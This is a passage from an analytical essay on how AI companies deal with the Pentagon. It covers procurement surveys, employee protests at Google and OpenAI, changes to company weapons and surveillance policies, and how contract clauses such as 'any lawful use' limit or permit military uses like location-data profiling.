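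Bowne favours other transaction agreements because they allow what the firms asked for. The evidence that firms want those features is stronger than the evidence that they prefer this type of contract. When he asked whether firms would prefer a standard contract to an other transaction agreement, 47% had no opinion, and he left the question out of his main analysis because many respondents did not know the difference. Interviewees who had used both preferred other transaction agreements, but said that officials often put the standard clauses back in, which removes much of the benefit. Negotiating every clause can take months, and a successful prototype may still be left out of the long-term budget.

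The theory also rests on firms' stated preferences. Bowne did not test whether contracts with these features attract more bidders or produce better software. Firms are likely to prefer terms that benefit them, and some of the rules they dislike exist to prevent fraud or to let a losing bidder challenge an unfair award.

Flournoy (2023), a former senior Pentagon official, reaches similar conclusions in *AI Is Already at War*. She urges the Pentagon to state the problem and the standards that a solution must meet, and then let companies compete to solve it. She also wants end users to give feedback during development, and officials who buy commercial technology to have a special career path. She has advised two companies that sell AI to the military, so her view is not wholly independent of the sellers' either.

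### Does procedure really deter firms more than ethics?

Bowne, an Air Force lawyer, told participants about his job and acknowledges that it probably affected the process. The firms most opposed to military work had little reason to answer his survey, so the 259 invited firms that are missing from the results could be more hostile than the 111 that took part.

Seventy-one firms named the lengthy process as a reason not to work with the Pentagon, and eight named ethical concerns. The missing firms would have to be very different to reverse that ranking. For the two reasons to tie, about a quarter of the missing firms would have to object on ethical grounds but not to the delay. This is possible, but it is a lot to assume about firms that Bowne picked because their products looked useful to the military.

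A more serious problem is that firms already selling to the Pentagon dominate the sample. They know its paperwork and have settled any moral doubts well enough to sign a contract. When they list reasons not to work with the Pentagon, they are mostly describing what annoys them about a customer they have accepted. The 26 respondents whose firms had never carried out a Pentagon contract could best explain why firms stay away, but Bowne does not report their answers separately because he thought his subgroups were too small to compare reliably.

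The stated deal-breakers also call for some caution. More than half of those who answered said that a wait of over six months would rule out a contract, yet most of the sample had worked for an institution known for such waits. Similarly, according to Bowne, most of the firms that said they would refuse, on ethical grounds, a contract that might put their product on a weapon system were already supplying AI to the Pentagon. Some may have had contracts that carried no such risk, but others had probably overstated how firm they would be.

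The survey's average is a poor guide to frontier AI companies. It gives a ten-person start-up the same weight as a technology giant, and because the answers are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether any company that now builds frontier models took part. Refusals also matter more when there are few suppliers. If nine in a hundred image-recognition firms refuse weapons work, the Pentagon can buy from the other 91, but it had only four frontier suppliers in 2025, and one refusal removed a quarter of them.

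Procedure is also a smaller obstacle for these companies. A company with Anthropic's revenue can pay for procurement lawyers and wait a year for its money, and it does not need the Pentagon's money to grow. War on the Rocks, a defence and security publication, puts new venture funding for the leading AI model companies at $178 billion in the first quarter of 2026, about three times what the Pentagon requested for AI and its joint command-and-control programme for the whole 2027 fiscal year. Such a company can care more about how the military uses its model than about paperwork.

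Bowne's survey contains little about such limits. He asked about lethal use, but none of his published survey questions mentions surveillance, one of the two uses that Anthropic would not allow. The Pentagon had also adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020, and firms that trusted it at the time of the survey might answer differently under other leaders or rules.

### Faster buying, fixed terms

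The Trump administration has since adopted much of what Bowne recommended. In March 2025 Hegseth made other transaction agreements and open calls for commercial products the default for buying software through the Pentagon's software acquisition pathway. In April Trump signed an executive order directing the Pentagon to look first to commercial products and generally prefer other transaction agreements.

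The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 went further, describing contracting processes, testing and security approvals for military networks as "blockers" and setting up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive them. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary on the strategy, argues that this turns oversight from a basic requirement into something officials can negotiate away. Bowne's respondents would have welcomed fewer approvals. But his interviewees also valued the Pentagon's approval as proof to civilian customers that a product was secure, and that approval will be weaker proof if the Pentagon skips the checks. Flournoy had wanted faster purchasing along with more testing staff and better testing methods, especially where AI plays a part in the use of force.

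The same strategy made the "any lawful use" clause compulsory, which goes against Bowne's advice because companies can't negotiate one of the most important terms. In his survey, 26% of respondents said mandatory clauses would keep them from working with the Pentagon. They were probably thinking of accounting rules and data rights, but a company that wants to restrict the use of its model has a stronger reason to object. The dispute with Anthropic was about permitted uses, not delay or paperwork. One case can't show what most companies would do, but it does show that easier procedures are not enough to keep a supplier that objects to how its product may be used.

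A company that avoids defence work because it dislikes the Pentagon's terms may still end up subject to them. The Pentagon buys more technology than any other part of the federal government, and Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's contract requirements can spread beyond military systems and become rules in practice. Companies therefore have a reason to stay and negotiate the terms, even when the contract itself is worth little to them.

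## Employee protest and company pledges on weapons

Ethics was a minor obstacle for the executives in Bowne's study, but their engineers may disagree, and a company can't deliver AI without its engineers. In 2018 a staff protest led Google to give up a Pentagon contract and publish a pledge not to build AI for weapons. Google dropped the pledge in 2025, and in 2026 it agreed to classified military work despite a protest letter that about a thousand employees eventually signed.

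### How staff can limit what a company sells

Employees' power over contracts comes from the work they can withhold, and it is greatest when few other people could do that work. In 2018, nine engineers in Google's cloud division reportedly refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that physically separates one customer's data from everyone else's. Google needed the feature to compete for sensitive government work, but postponed it after they objected. The engineers were able to delay it because they were among the few who knew how to build it.

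An employee letter gives managers an idea of how many people might leave, and press coverage of it may put off recruits, but even thousands of signatures do not stop any work by themselves. A resignation shows more conviction, but it removes a critic from the company. Staff can also back a competitor that has taken the position they want their own employer to take. In March 2026, more than 30 employees of Google and OpenAI, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026).

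### Project Maven and Google's pledge

For Project Maven, Google supplied software that identified objects such as vehicles in drone footage, so analysts did not have to watch all of it. Google described this as a non-offensive use. The objectors thought that identifying objects in drone footage was too close to bombing them. The contract was reportedly worth only about $9 million at first, but managers hoped it would lead to much more military business.

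In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel the project and to promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". About a dozen people resigned. Google's leaders defended the contract for several weeks, then told staff on June 1 that they would not renew it when it ran out in 2019.

Pichai published the company's AI Principles six days later, pledging that Google would not design or deploy AI for weapons or other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to ...". Google also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". The protesters had asked for more. Google completed the existing contract, and Pichai said it would continue to work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training and recruitment.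 The words "principal purpose" also left room for general-purpose products, which are rarely built mainly to injure people.

Still, the principles had some effect on what Google sold. In October 2018 the company withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would comply with the principles. Google also lacked some of the security approvals the contract required, so ethics was not the only reason.

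The protest changed which company did the work on Maven, but the Pentagon continued the project and still got its software. Palantir took over much of the work, and in 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on the company's Maven contract to about $1.3 billion.

### How the companies loosened their rules

Google dropped its weapons pledge on February 4, 2025, when it revised its AI Principles and removed the list of applications it would not pursue. By then it had won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, as The Next Web notes. It had also dismissed about 50 employees in 2024 after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government.

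Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, gave the company's reasons in a blog post. They pointed to a "global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead it, and that companies and governments with democratic values should therefore work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security. The old principles already allowed work with governments, and Hassabis and Manyika did not explain why their argument required dropping the ban on weapons. Alex Turner, a former DeepMind research scientist, recounts in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Hassabis later insisted the principles "haven't changed".

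Three other companies had already made room for national-security customers.

| Company and date | Earlier rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" | No use of the service to "develop or use weapons" |
| Anthropic, June 2024 | One general usage policy, which banned "the design or use of weapons" | Selected agencies may use Claude for "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis"; the weapons ban stays |
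| Meta, November 2024 | No use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" | American agencies and their contractors may use Llama for "defense and national security applications"; the ban stays for others |
| Google, February 2025 | No weapons, and no surveillance that violates accepted norms | "Appropriate human oversight", and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" |

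OpenAI's old policy banned all military work. Its new policy allowed armed forces to use its service for purposes other than weapons, and the company cited cybersecurity work with a Pentagon research agency as an example of what it wanted to permit. In December 2024, it announced a partnership with Anduril on defending against hostile drones. The partnership is easy to defend ethically, but harder to reconcile with a ban on helping to "develop or use weapons".

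Anthropic kept more of its rules at first. Its June 2024 exceptions allowed work such as uncovering foreign influence campaigns and warning of possible military activity, but kept a ban on "malicious cyber operations". By January 2026, its terms for defence customers allowed offensive cyber operations. Anthropic had therefore already made concessions before its dispute with the Pentagon over the two restrictions that remained.

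Meta made an exception to its ban on military use of Llama days after Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool on an older version of the model. Meta could not stop them because Llama is an open-weight model, so the ban had kept out only those who complied with it, including American contractors such as Lockheed Martin.

All four companies wrote these rules themselves and could rewrite them without anyone's consent. The 2018 protesters had won a published policy but had no legal way to hold Google to it once its managers changed their minds.

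### The protests of 2026

Protest resumed in February 2026, when the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its restrictions. Employees of Google and OpenAI published a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking both companies to refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for "autonomously killing people without human oversight". Early on, The Decoder counted 175 signatories from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* later reported more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* subsequently reported that the total was approaching a thousand.

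More than 100 of Google's AI staff also wrote to Dean, asking for the same two limits on Gemini. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) reports that a coalition of unions and other groups representing workers at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft also asked those companies to refuse the Pentagon's demands.

OpenAI still signed its agreement with the Pentagon on February 27. At least one senior employee resigned and some customers boycotted ChatGPT, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Critics inside OpenAI could count this as a partial success, although the Pentagon kept its supplier. Customers were also protesting, so it is hard to say how much the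 staff achieved by themselves.

The dispute at Google peaked in April, when more than 580 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, signed a letter urging Pichai to refuse all classified work for the Pentagon. Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai* (2026) explains that they asked for a complete refusal because staff cannot find out how the military uses a model on a secret network. Employees therefore could not have checked whether a promise to avoid certain uses was kept. The letter eventually gathered around a thousand signatures. Separately, more than 100 DeepMind employees demanded that nobody use DeepMind's research or models for weapons development or autonomous targeting, according to The Next Web.

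Google signed anyway, allowing the Pentagon to use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Its managers told staff in a memo that the company "proudly" works with the American military. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues did not know about the deal because Google had never clearly announced it to them.

Turner had spent two months trying to prevent the agreement. He raised it with Dean over lunch, wrote directly to the chief executive and proposed his own framework, which he says nobody evaluated. Senior managers had insisted that Google would not give in. He had access to some of the most influential people in the company, so his failure suggests that lack of access was not the main problem.

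Some staff then left. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director resigned in June over the Pentagon contracts. In October the research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned from DeepMind. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) points out that she objected to its current military contracts, not to a speculative AI catastrophe. The BBC spoke to several other DeepMind workers who had left or were about to, according to *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (Slashdot, 2026). None of these departures has led Google to give up the agreement.

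DeepMind's staff in Britain are also trying to form a union. In an internal vote, 98% of participating Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind were in favour, though Fortune (2026) notes that DeepMind's wider workforce had not voted. The organisers want Google to stop the Israeli and American militaries from using its AI, restore its old pledge on weapons and surveillance, set up an independent ethics body, and give individuals the right to refuse projects on moral grounds. According to Middle East Eye, DeepMind staff around the world have also considered "research strikes".

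Google declined to recognise the unions in May but agreed to talks through a public mediation body (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). The talks did not produce an agreement, and on November 12 the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the British state body that handles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports roughly 1,000 eligible staff, while Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) reports 1,200. As of December 1, Steinhorn expected a vote soon.

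Even a clear win for the union might not settle whether Google works on weapons. When British law compels a company to recognise a union, the company has to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but not over its choice of customers. The organisers hope for a collective agreement that includes a right to refuse certain projects, which would probably require Google's consent.

### Why the protest worked in 2018 and failed in 2026

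Roughly 3.5% of the workforce signed the Maven letter in early 2018, when Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 85,000 employees. About 0.5% signed the 2026 letter, by which time Alphabet had about 190,000. The comparison is crude, since the later signatories included senior DeepMind researchers whom Google would struggle to replace. But managers could reasonably conclude that most employees would keep working.

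Organising had also become harder. Laura Nolan, an engineer who left Google over Maven, says the company closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the Maven protest. A threat to resign also carries less weight with an employer that is already cutting jobs, and Nolan says layoffs have weakened employees across the industry. She adds that managers think AI may be able to replace engineers.

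Refusing military work had also become riskier. Google gave up a small contract in 2018 without serious punishment, but in 2026 its managers had just seen the government designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing similar terms. Google's competitors had also signed, so it could tell its staff that refusing would hurt the company without keeping AI off classified networks.

Refusing military work also became harder. Engineers could decline to join Maven because it was a separate project, but Gemini is a general-purpose model that Google sells widely. Anyone who improves its reasoning also improves it for the Pentagon, whether or not they agreed to military work. The only sure way to avoid contributing is to stop working on the model, which for many DeepMind researchers would mean quitting.

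The protesters' arguments had, if anything, become more respectable, but this did not make up for their loss of leverage. Fortune (2026) reports that Jack Shanahan, the retired general who ran Maven during the first protest, called Anthropic's limits "reasonable" and said he had more sympathy for the company than he had for Google in 2018.

Staff protest seems to work when the company can give up the contract without losing much, the engineers can identify the work and refuse to do it, and managers fear losing the people who object. Google met all three conditions in 2018. Microsoft met the first in 2025, when it cut off some services to an Israeli military unit under pressure from employees, investors and the press. This pattern rests on very few cases. Anthropic's chief executive himself insisted on the limits, so the company's refusal is not another example of successful staff protest.

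### What engineers object to

In September and October 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Of the 3,030 people they contacted, 524 completed at least part of the survey. Each respondent saw two of three military applications and said whether they would support or oppose other researchers working on them in the country where the respondent worked or studied.

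| Application | Strongly opposed | Average answer (−2 = strongly oppose, 2 = strongly support) |
|---|---|---|
| Military logistics | 6% | 0.5 |
| Surveillance tools for intelligence agencies | 20% | −0.3 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 58% | −1.3 |

Of the same researchers, 59% supported Google's withdrawal from Maven and 9% opposed it. If their own organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to. Saying this in a survey is easier than doing it, and respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities, so for many of them the question of leaving a company over a weapons contract was hypothetical.

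RAND, an American research institute, asked about more uses in a survey (Ryseff et al., 2022). Between December 2020 and April 2021, 1,178 software engineers responded, according to ExecutiveGov (2022). They worked at large Silicon Valley companies or defence contractors, or had graduated from leading computer science departments.

Most of the engineers surveyed were comfortable with a wide range of military uses, and had very few objections to AI that audits payments, helps after natural disasters or manages battlefield supplies, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. About a third of those at the Silicon Valley companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses. Among all respondents, 71% were uncomfortable with AI that would use lethal force without supervision. Respondents also had significant concerns about AI that recommends lethal force but leaves the decision to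 a person, which suggests that human approval reassures some engineers but not all.

Only 1.1% of the people RAND approached responded, giving 1,178 answers from about 107,000 invitations. The Pentagon paid for the survey, and engineers who distrust the military may have ignored the invitation, while people with strong views on either side may have been more likely to reply. The percentages are therefore unreliable as estimates for the whole profession. The differences between uses are more reliable, because the same people answered about each use and Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in another group.

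CSET's 2019 survey had 164 respondents and a response rate of 1.4%. About 38% felt positive about working on Pentagon projects, 24% felt negative, and the rest were neutral. In an experiment within the survey, respondents were more willing to work on humanitarian projects than on battlefield ones.

These three surveys took place before ChatGPT's release and the dispute over Anthropic. More recently, *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States, focusing on the 90 who were in their fourth year or had just graduated. Of these 90, 48% had no concern about the military using their labour, and 30% were concerned or strongly concerned. Of the listed factors in choosing a job, respondents on average ranked pay highest and ethics lowest.

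Several students who were concerned about military use said their willingness to work for a company depended on what their own team would be doing. One would have felt differently about a company that directly developed arms. Another said that a company's cloud services for the military would not stop them from applying. The sample is small, and Abdalla and colleagues recruited it partly through university forums on Reddit, so it cannot represent all students.

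One survey finding may help explain why protests attract few signatures. Although 30% of the respondents were concerned about military use, they estimated that only 17% of people in the field shared that concern. Someone who expects to be almost alone has less reason to sign a letter and more reason to worry about how their boss will react. If engineers at AI companies also underestimate how many of their peers are concerned, a public count of signatures could encourage others to sign.

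### Reluctance and the $53 billion

In *How Big Tech and Silicon Valley are Transforming the Military-Industrial Complex*, a paper for Brown University's Costs of War project, González (2024) concludes that technology firms' reluctance to work with the military is largely a myth. He finds that large technology firms won American military and intelligence contracts with combined ceilings of at least $53 billion from 2019 to 2022, mostly after Google had left Maven.

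A high contract ceiling is good evidence that a company wanted the business, since nobody has to bid, and that officials expected they might need a lot of what it sells. But it is only an upper limit on what the government pays. For example, the Pentagon's $9 billion cloud contract of December 2022 covers Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which compete for individual orders and are guaranteed only a token sum. In 2021 the army agreed to buy up to $21.9 billion of combat headsets from Microsoft over ten years. The headsets had technical problems, and Anduril took over the programme in 2025, by which time the army had bought only a fraction of the planned number.

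A contract ceiling also doesn't show what the engineers thought of the work. Executives sign the contracts and can often staff a project with people who don't mind it. Much of the money was for products such as cloud computing, which most engineers in the surveys probably wouldn't have objected to. González's total is strong evidence against the idea that Silicon Valley refuses to work with the military. It is much weaker evidence about autonomous weapons, where the surveys found the strongest opposition, because a company can sell the Pentagon billions of dollars' worth of data storage and still refuse to build a drone that chooses its own targets.

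## How limits on military use are written and enforced

A company willing to store the Pentagon's data but not to steer its drones has to state that limit in its terms. On a classified network, the person who judges whether a particular use breaks those terms nearly always works for the military.

### Three ways to write a limit

Anthropic's ban on the mass surveillance of Americans is a named use restriction that applies even if the surveillance is legal. The company can change the ban alone if it appears only in its usage policy, but both sides must agree to a change if it appears in a signed contract. In its complaint against the government, Anthropic based its restrictions on its knowledge of Claude's flaws and of the model's ability to automate the analysis of citizens' data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*. That knowledge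 gives the company a reasonable claim to interpret its own rule, but the military will have an interpretation too.

The two may well differ, because nobody has defined how many people must be watched for surveillance to count as "mass". ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), a court filing by two civil-liberties groups that support Anthropic, cites press reports that the company did not object to the use of Claude on information collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). One part of that law lets agencies target foreigners abroad without a warrant. In doing so, agencies also collect many Americans' messages, which some people would call mass surveillance.

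An "any lawful use" clause lets the military use a model for anything the law permits, and in practice the Pentagon's lawyers decide what that includes. Hegseth made the clause compulsory in January 2026 and gave officials 180 days to put it into contracts. He also told them to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, thinks this instruction can reasonably be read to cover a company's safety software as well as its contract terms. She argues that contracts are a poor substitute for legislation on such questions.

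There is a good argument for the clause. A commander in the middle of an operation does not want to discover that a supplier's policy forbids the next step, and voters can remove the politicians who make the law but not a company's managers. However, the military's lawyers may interpret the law broadly and in secret. For nearly a decade, the National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of virtually every phone call to, from or within the United States. It relied on a statute covering records "relevant" to foreign intelligence investigations, and the public did not know how broadly the government interpreted that word.

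The uses the clause permits also change with the law. Congress or a court can widen or narrow them without changing the contract, and the Pentagon can do the same by rewriting its own directives. The Federation of American Scientists' *What exactly does “all lawful use” of AI mean?* calls lawfulness "a legal floor" that will look shakier as AI improves.

OpenAI agreed to a clause that permits lawful use but cites particular laws and directives, including the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches, and Executive Order 12333, which covers intelligence work. These rules already bind the Pentagon, so citing them helps the company only if the contract lets it act on a breach or holds the Pentagon to their current wording even if they are later loosened.

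OpenAI says its contract fixes the applicable laws and policies as they stood at signing. In the contract language it has published, however, only the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons carries a date, apart from the years in the names of statutes. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* quotes OpenAI's national security lead as saying that the company "intended" the contract to refer to the law at the time of signing, which is weaker than saying so in the contract. Tillipman notes that even if the wording is frozen, the two sides agree on its meaning only until the government changes its interpretation.

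| | Named use restriction | "Any lawful use" | Lawful use, with cited rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who interprets it first | The company and the military, perhaps differently | The military's lawyers | The military's lawyers |
| Who can change the limit | The company alone if it is only in a policy; both sides if it is in a contract | Congress, the courts, the president and, for its own directives, the Pentagon | The same bodies, unless the contract freezes the rules; both sides can amend the text |
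| If the law becomes looser | The ban remains | The military may do more | Depends on whether the freeze holds |

### The July 2025 agreements

The Pentagon's first agreements with the frontier AI companies focused heavily on collaboration. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted. The news site obtained them through a freedom-of-information lawsuit, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

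Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", in work ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". The amounts on public record are far smaller than the agreements' $200 million ceilings. HigherGov, a site that tracks federal contracts, lists the potential value of OpenAI's award as $1,999,999, about 1% of the ceiling, and Google's as a dollar less. Outsiders can't easily follow later payments because agreements of this type, called "other transaction agreements", are exempt from disclosure on the government's main spending website, as Poulson explains.

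All four agreements provide for sharing information in both directions. The military could give the companies test data, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies would comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy and brief officials on how well their models performed and what future models might do. Google would also report on how America's adversaries use AI and lead seminars on "responsible AI". Engineers and policy specialists from all four companies would join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, where people work through a simulated crisis.

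The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own upcoming models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest. A seller does have an obvious reason to emphasize some risks and omit others. But the companies know more than anyone else about their unreleased models, so the Pentagon should ask them and have someone independent check the answers.

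Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher, sees a contradiction between the companies' limits on autonomous weapons and contract language about refining models for "autonomous systems". The phrase alone does not establish one, because an autonomous system can be a weapon, a self-driving supply truck or a program that sorts invoices. As the project grew, new versions of the contracts added deliverables whose descriptions might settle the matter, but the government redacted those descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

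In 2025 the companies' own policies still applied to at least some of this work. When OpenAI announced its pilot programme with the Pentagon, it said all uses had to be consistent with its usage policies. According to Tillipman, Anthropic says its Pentagon contracts never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons among the intended uses.

### OpenAI's agreement for classified networks

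OpenAI announced three "red lines" for its February 2026 agreement: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system that scores citizens. The contract language it published is narrower. It says OpenAI's system may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, so it would not forbid the system from directing a weapon that the Pentagon decided did not need human control. The ban on high-stakes decisions likewise covers only those that already require a person's approval.

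Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* makes a similar point about Altman's first announcement, in which he promised "human responsibility for the use of force". That promise is close to what Pentagon policy already required and falls short of Anthropic's ban. Beyond that promise, OpenAI relies on keeping its models in the cloud.

The original surveillance clause in OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which seems to allow monitoring with some constraints. After a weekend of criticism, Altman asked the Pentagon's Emil Michael to rework it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The new text, published on March 2, rules out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. This covers "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with personal data bought from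 companies. OpenAI said the Pentagon had also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement.

The March text is an improvement because it names a practice that the cited laws do not clearly forbid. But in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, Laperruque (2026), a surveillance specialist at CDT, objects to the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". Agencies that buy data in bulk usually describe the Americans in it as incidental, even though they know in advance that Americans will be there. Laperruque also asks whether an intelligence agency could get another part of the Pentagon to run a task for it. Tillipman suggests defining surveillance to include foreseeable by-products, or requiring a special procedure whenever the model produces information about a particular American.

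Other critics doubt OpenAI's account of the terms. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the army, told The Intercept (*OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, 2026) that he did not believe the contract excludes the intelligence agencies, because excluding them would keep OpenAI out of urgent work on the war with Iran. Carson co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic, so he is not a neutral judge. Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, said that only publishing the contract would clarify the terms. OpenAI's national security chief, Katrina Mulligan, told one questioner on X that she had no obligation to share the contract's language.

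Asked whether the Pentagon could analyse commercially available data at scale, Mulligan also mistakenly answered that it had "no legal authority to do this". The Pentagon believes that it has this authority, and has bought such data for years. Her mistake matters more than her refusal because a company that relies on the law to limit military use has to know what the military thinks the law allows.

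The Pentagon's willingness to sign also needs explaining, because it had just rejected similar limits from Anthropic. Tillipman argues that OpenAI's terms let the government interpret the limits, and so remove the risk that a supplier disables its model during an operation. The point about interpretation is persuasive, but the point about disabling the model is harder to reconcile with the technology, because OpenAI runs its models in the cloud and could block a request far more easily than Anthropic could. The Pentagon may have cared more about having the right to decide what the limits mean than about controlling the software.

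### What Google and xAI accepted

xAI agreed to "all lawful use" on classified systems by February 23, 2026, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026), four days before OpenAI signed. Little else about its terms is public. xAI also publishes little about the values it trains into Grok, as a researcher at the Cato Institute complained to Reason, so outsiders can't say with confidence what the model would refuse.

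More is known about Google's April agreement, although the contract is classified and the details come from one person who spoke to The Information, a technology news site. Reuters could not verify those details, according to its report carried by The Jerusalem Post. A source did confirm the "all lawful use" term to Axios, which reported it in *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

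According to The Information's source, the two sides agree that the military "should not" use Google's system for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". In contracts, "should" usually expresses a hope, while "shall" or "will" creates a duty. The sentence is also ambiguous. If the oversight condition applies to both uses, mass surveillance would be acceptable if a person supervised it. The contract also gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions. Turner, then at DeepMind, called this "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

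Google agreed to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, whereas OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own. This is probably the most important difference between the two deals, because the published limits on use are so loose in both. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* reports that Google describes its arrangement as access to its commercial models, "including on Google infrastructure", on standard industry terms. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon have accepted contract terms similar to Google's.

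### Location data under the three clauses

The Pentagon's purchases of location data show that the effect of a limit on military use depends on how the clause is written. Phone apps record where their users go, and data brokers collect and sell these records. In a January 2021 memo, the Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged that it had been buying location data from American phones for two and a half years. It kept the data in a separate database, which analysts could search with internal approval. The military's Special Operations Command bought access to Locate X, which lets a user draw a shape on a map, see which tracked phones were inside it and follow one of them elsewhere.

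Phone location records often have no names attached, but a few locations are usually enough to identify someone, since few people share both a home and a work address. An analyst could identify one phone's owner by hand, but a language model connected to the right databases could do it for thousands of phones and combine the results with browsing records and social media posts.

The government considers the purchases lawful, although the Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that the police needed a warrant to obtain seven days of a suspect's location records from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency calls the decision "narrow" and says it does not cover purchases. The 1986 law on stored communications restricts what the government can demand from communications providers but does not mention data brokers. A Pentagon manual permits the intentional collection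 of "publicly available" information about Americans, which includes anything the public can buy, if it is reasonably believed necessary for the department's work. According to Laperruque, no independent court has ruled on the purchases.

Suppose an army command buys six months of location records for 200,000 phones in an American city. It asks a model to name each phone's owner and write a profile that includes their home, workplace, place of worship and regular contacts.

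A restriction that names domestic mass surveillance forbids a military command from analysing data on 200,000 residents in bulk when it suspects none of them individually, even if it bought the data legally. The command's lawyers could argue about what "mass" means, but not very convincingly with that many people.

An "any lawful use" clause probably permits the military to build profiles of people from data it has bought. The Pentagon's lawyers have already approved buying the data, and they could treat the profiles as a faster way to read what the military owns. The company could object that *Carpenter* protects people against this kind of detailed record. But it would have to argue constitutional law with its customer after the profiles were built, and it might not know that they exist.

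OpenAI's February text leads to a similar answer because it cites the rules under which the military buys the data. The March text is better because it mentions bought data and because "deliberate tracking" seems a fair description of the command's effort to profile Americans.

In a variant of this case, the command buys a worldwide dataset to look for foreign smugglers, and Americans own 1% of the phones. Laperruque describes a real purchase of this kind, in which Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of them were Americans, the military acquired records on 980,000 Americans, arguably without "deliberate" tracking of any. The command could then ask the model about the Americans in its database. In defending its searches of FISA data, the government has long maintained that surveillance means collecting information, not searching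 it afterwards. On that view, even the March text might allow the profiles. Carson also doubts that the Pentagon would call such files "surveillance".

OpenAI would have a good reply, because its clause covers the "use" of bought data as well as its purchase, and a court might agree. But the case would depend on the meaning of "tracking", "surveillance" and "monitoring", and no contract definition of those words has been published. The named restriction would forbid the same profiles without a debate about what the command intended when it bought the data.

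### Refusals, filters and government models

A company can also build a limit into the software, for example by training the model to refuse certain requests. Developers show the model many examples of requests it should turn down and reward it for refusing. This training remains in the model wherever it is used, including on a secret network that the company can't access. The public version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to help rank targets for drone strikes.

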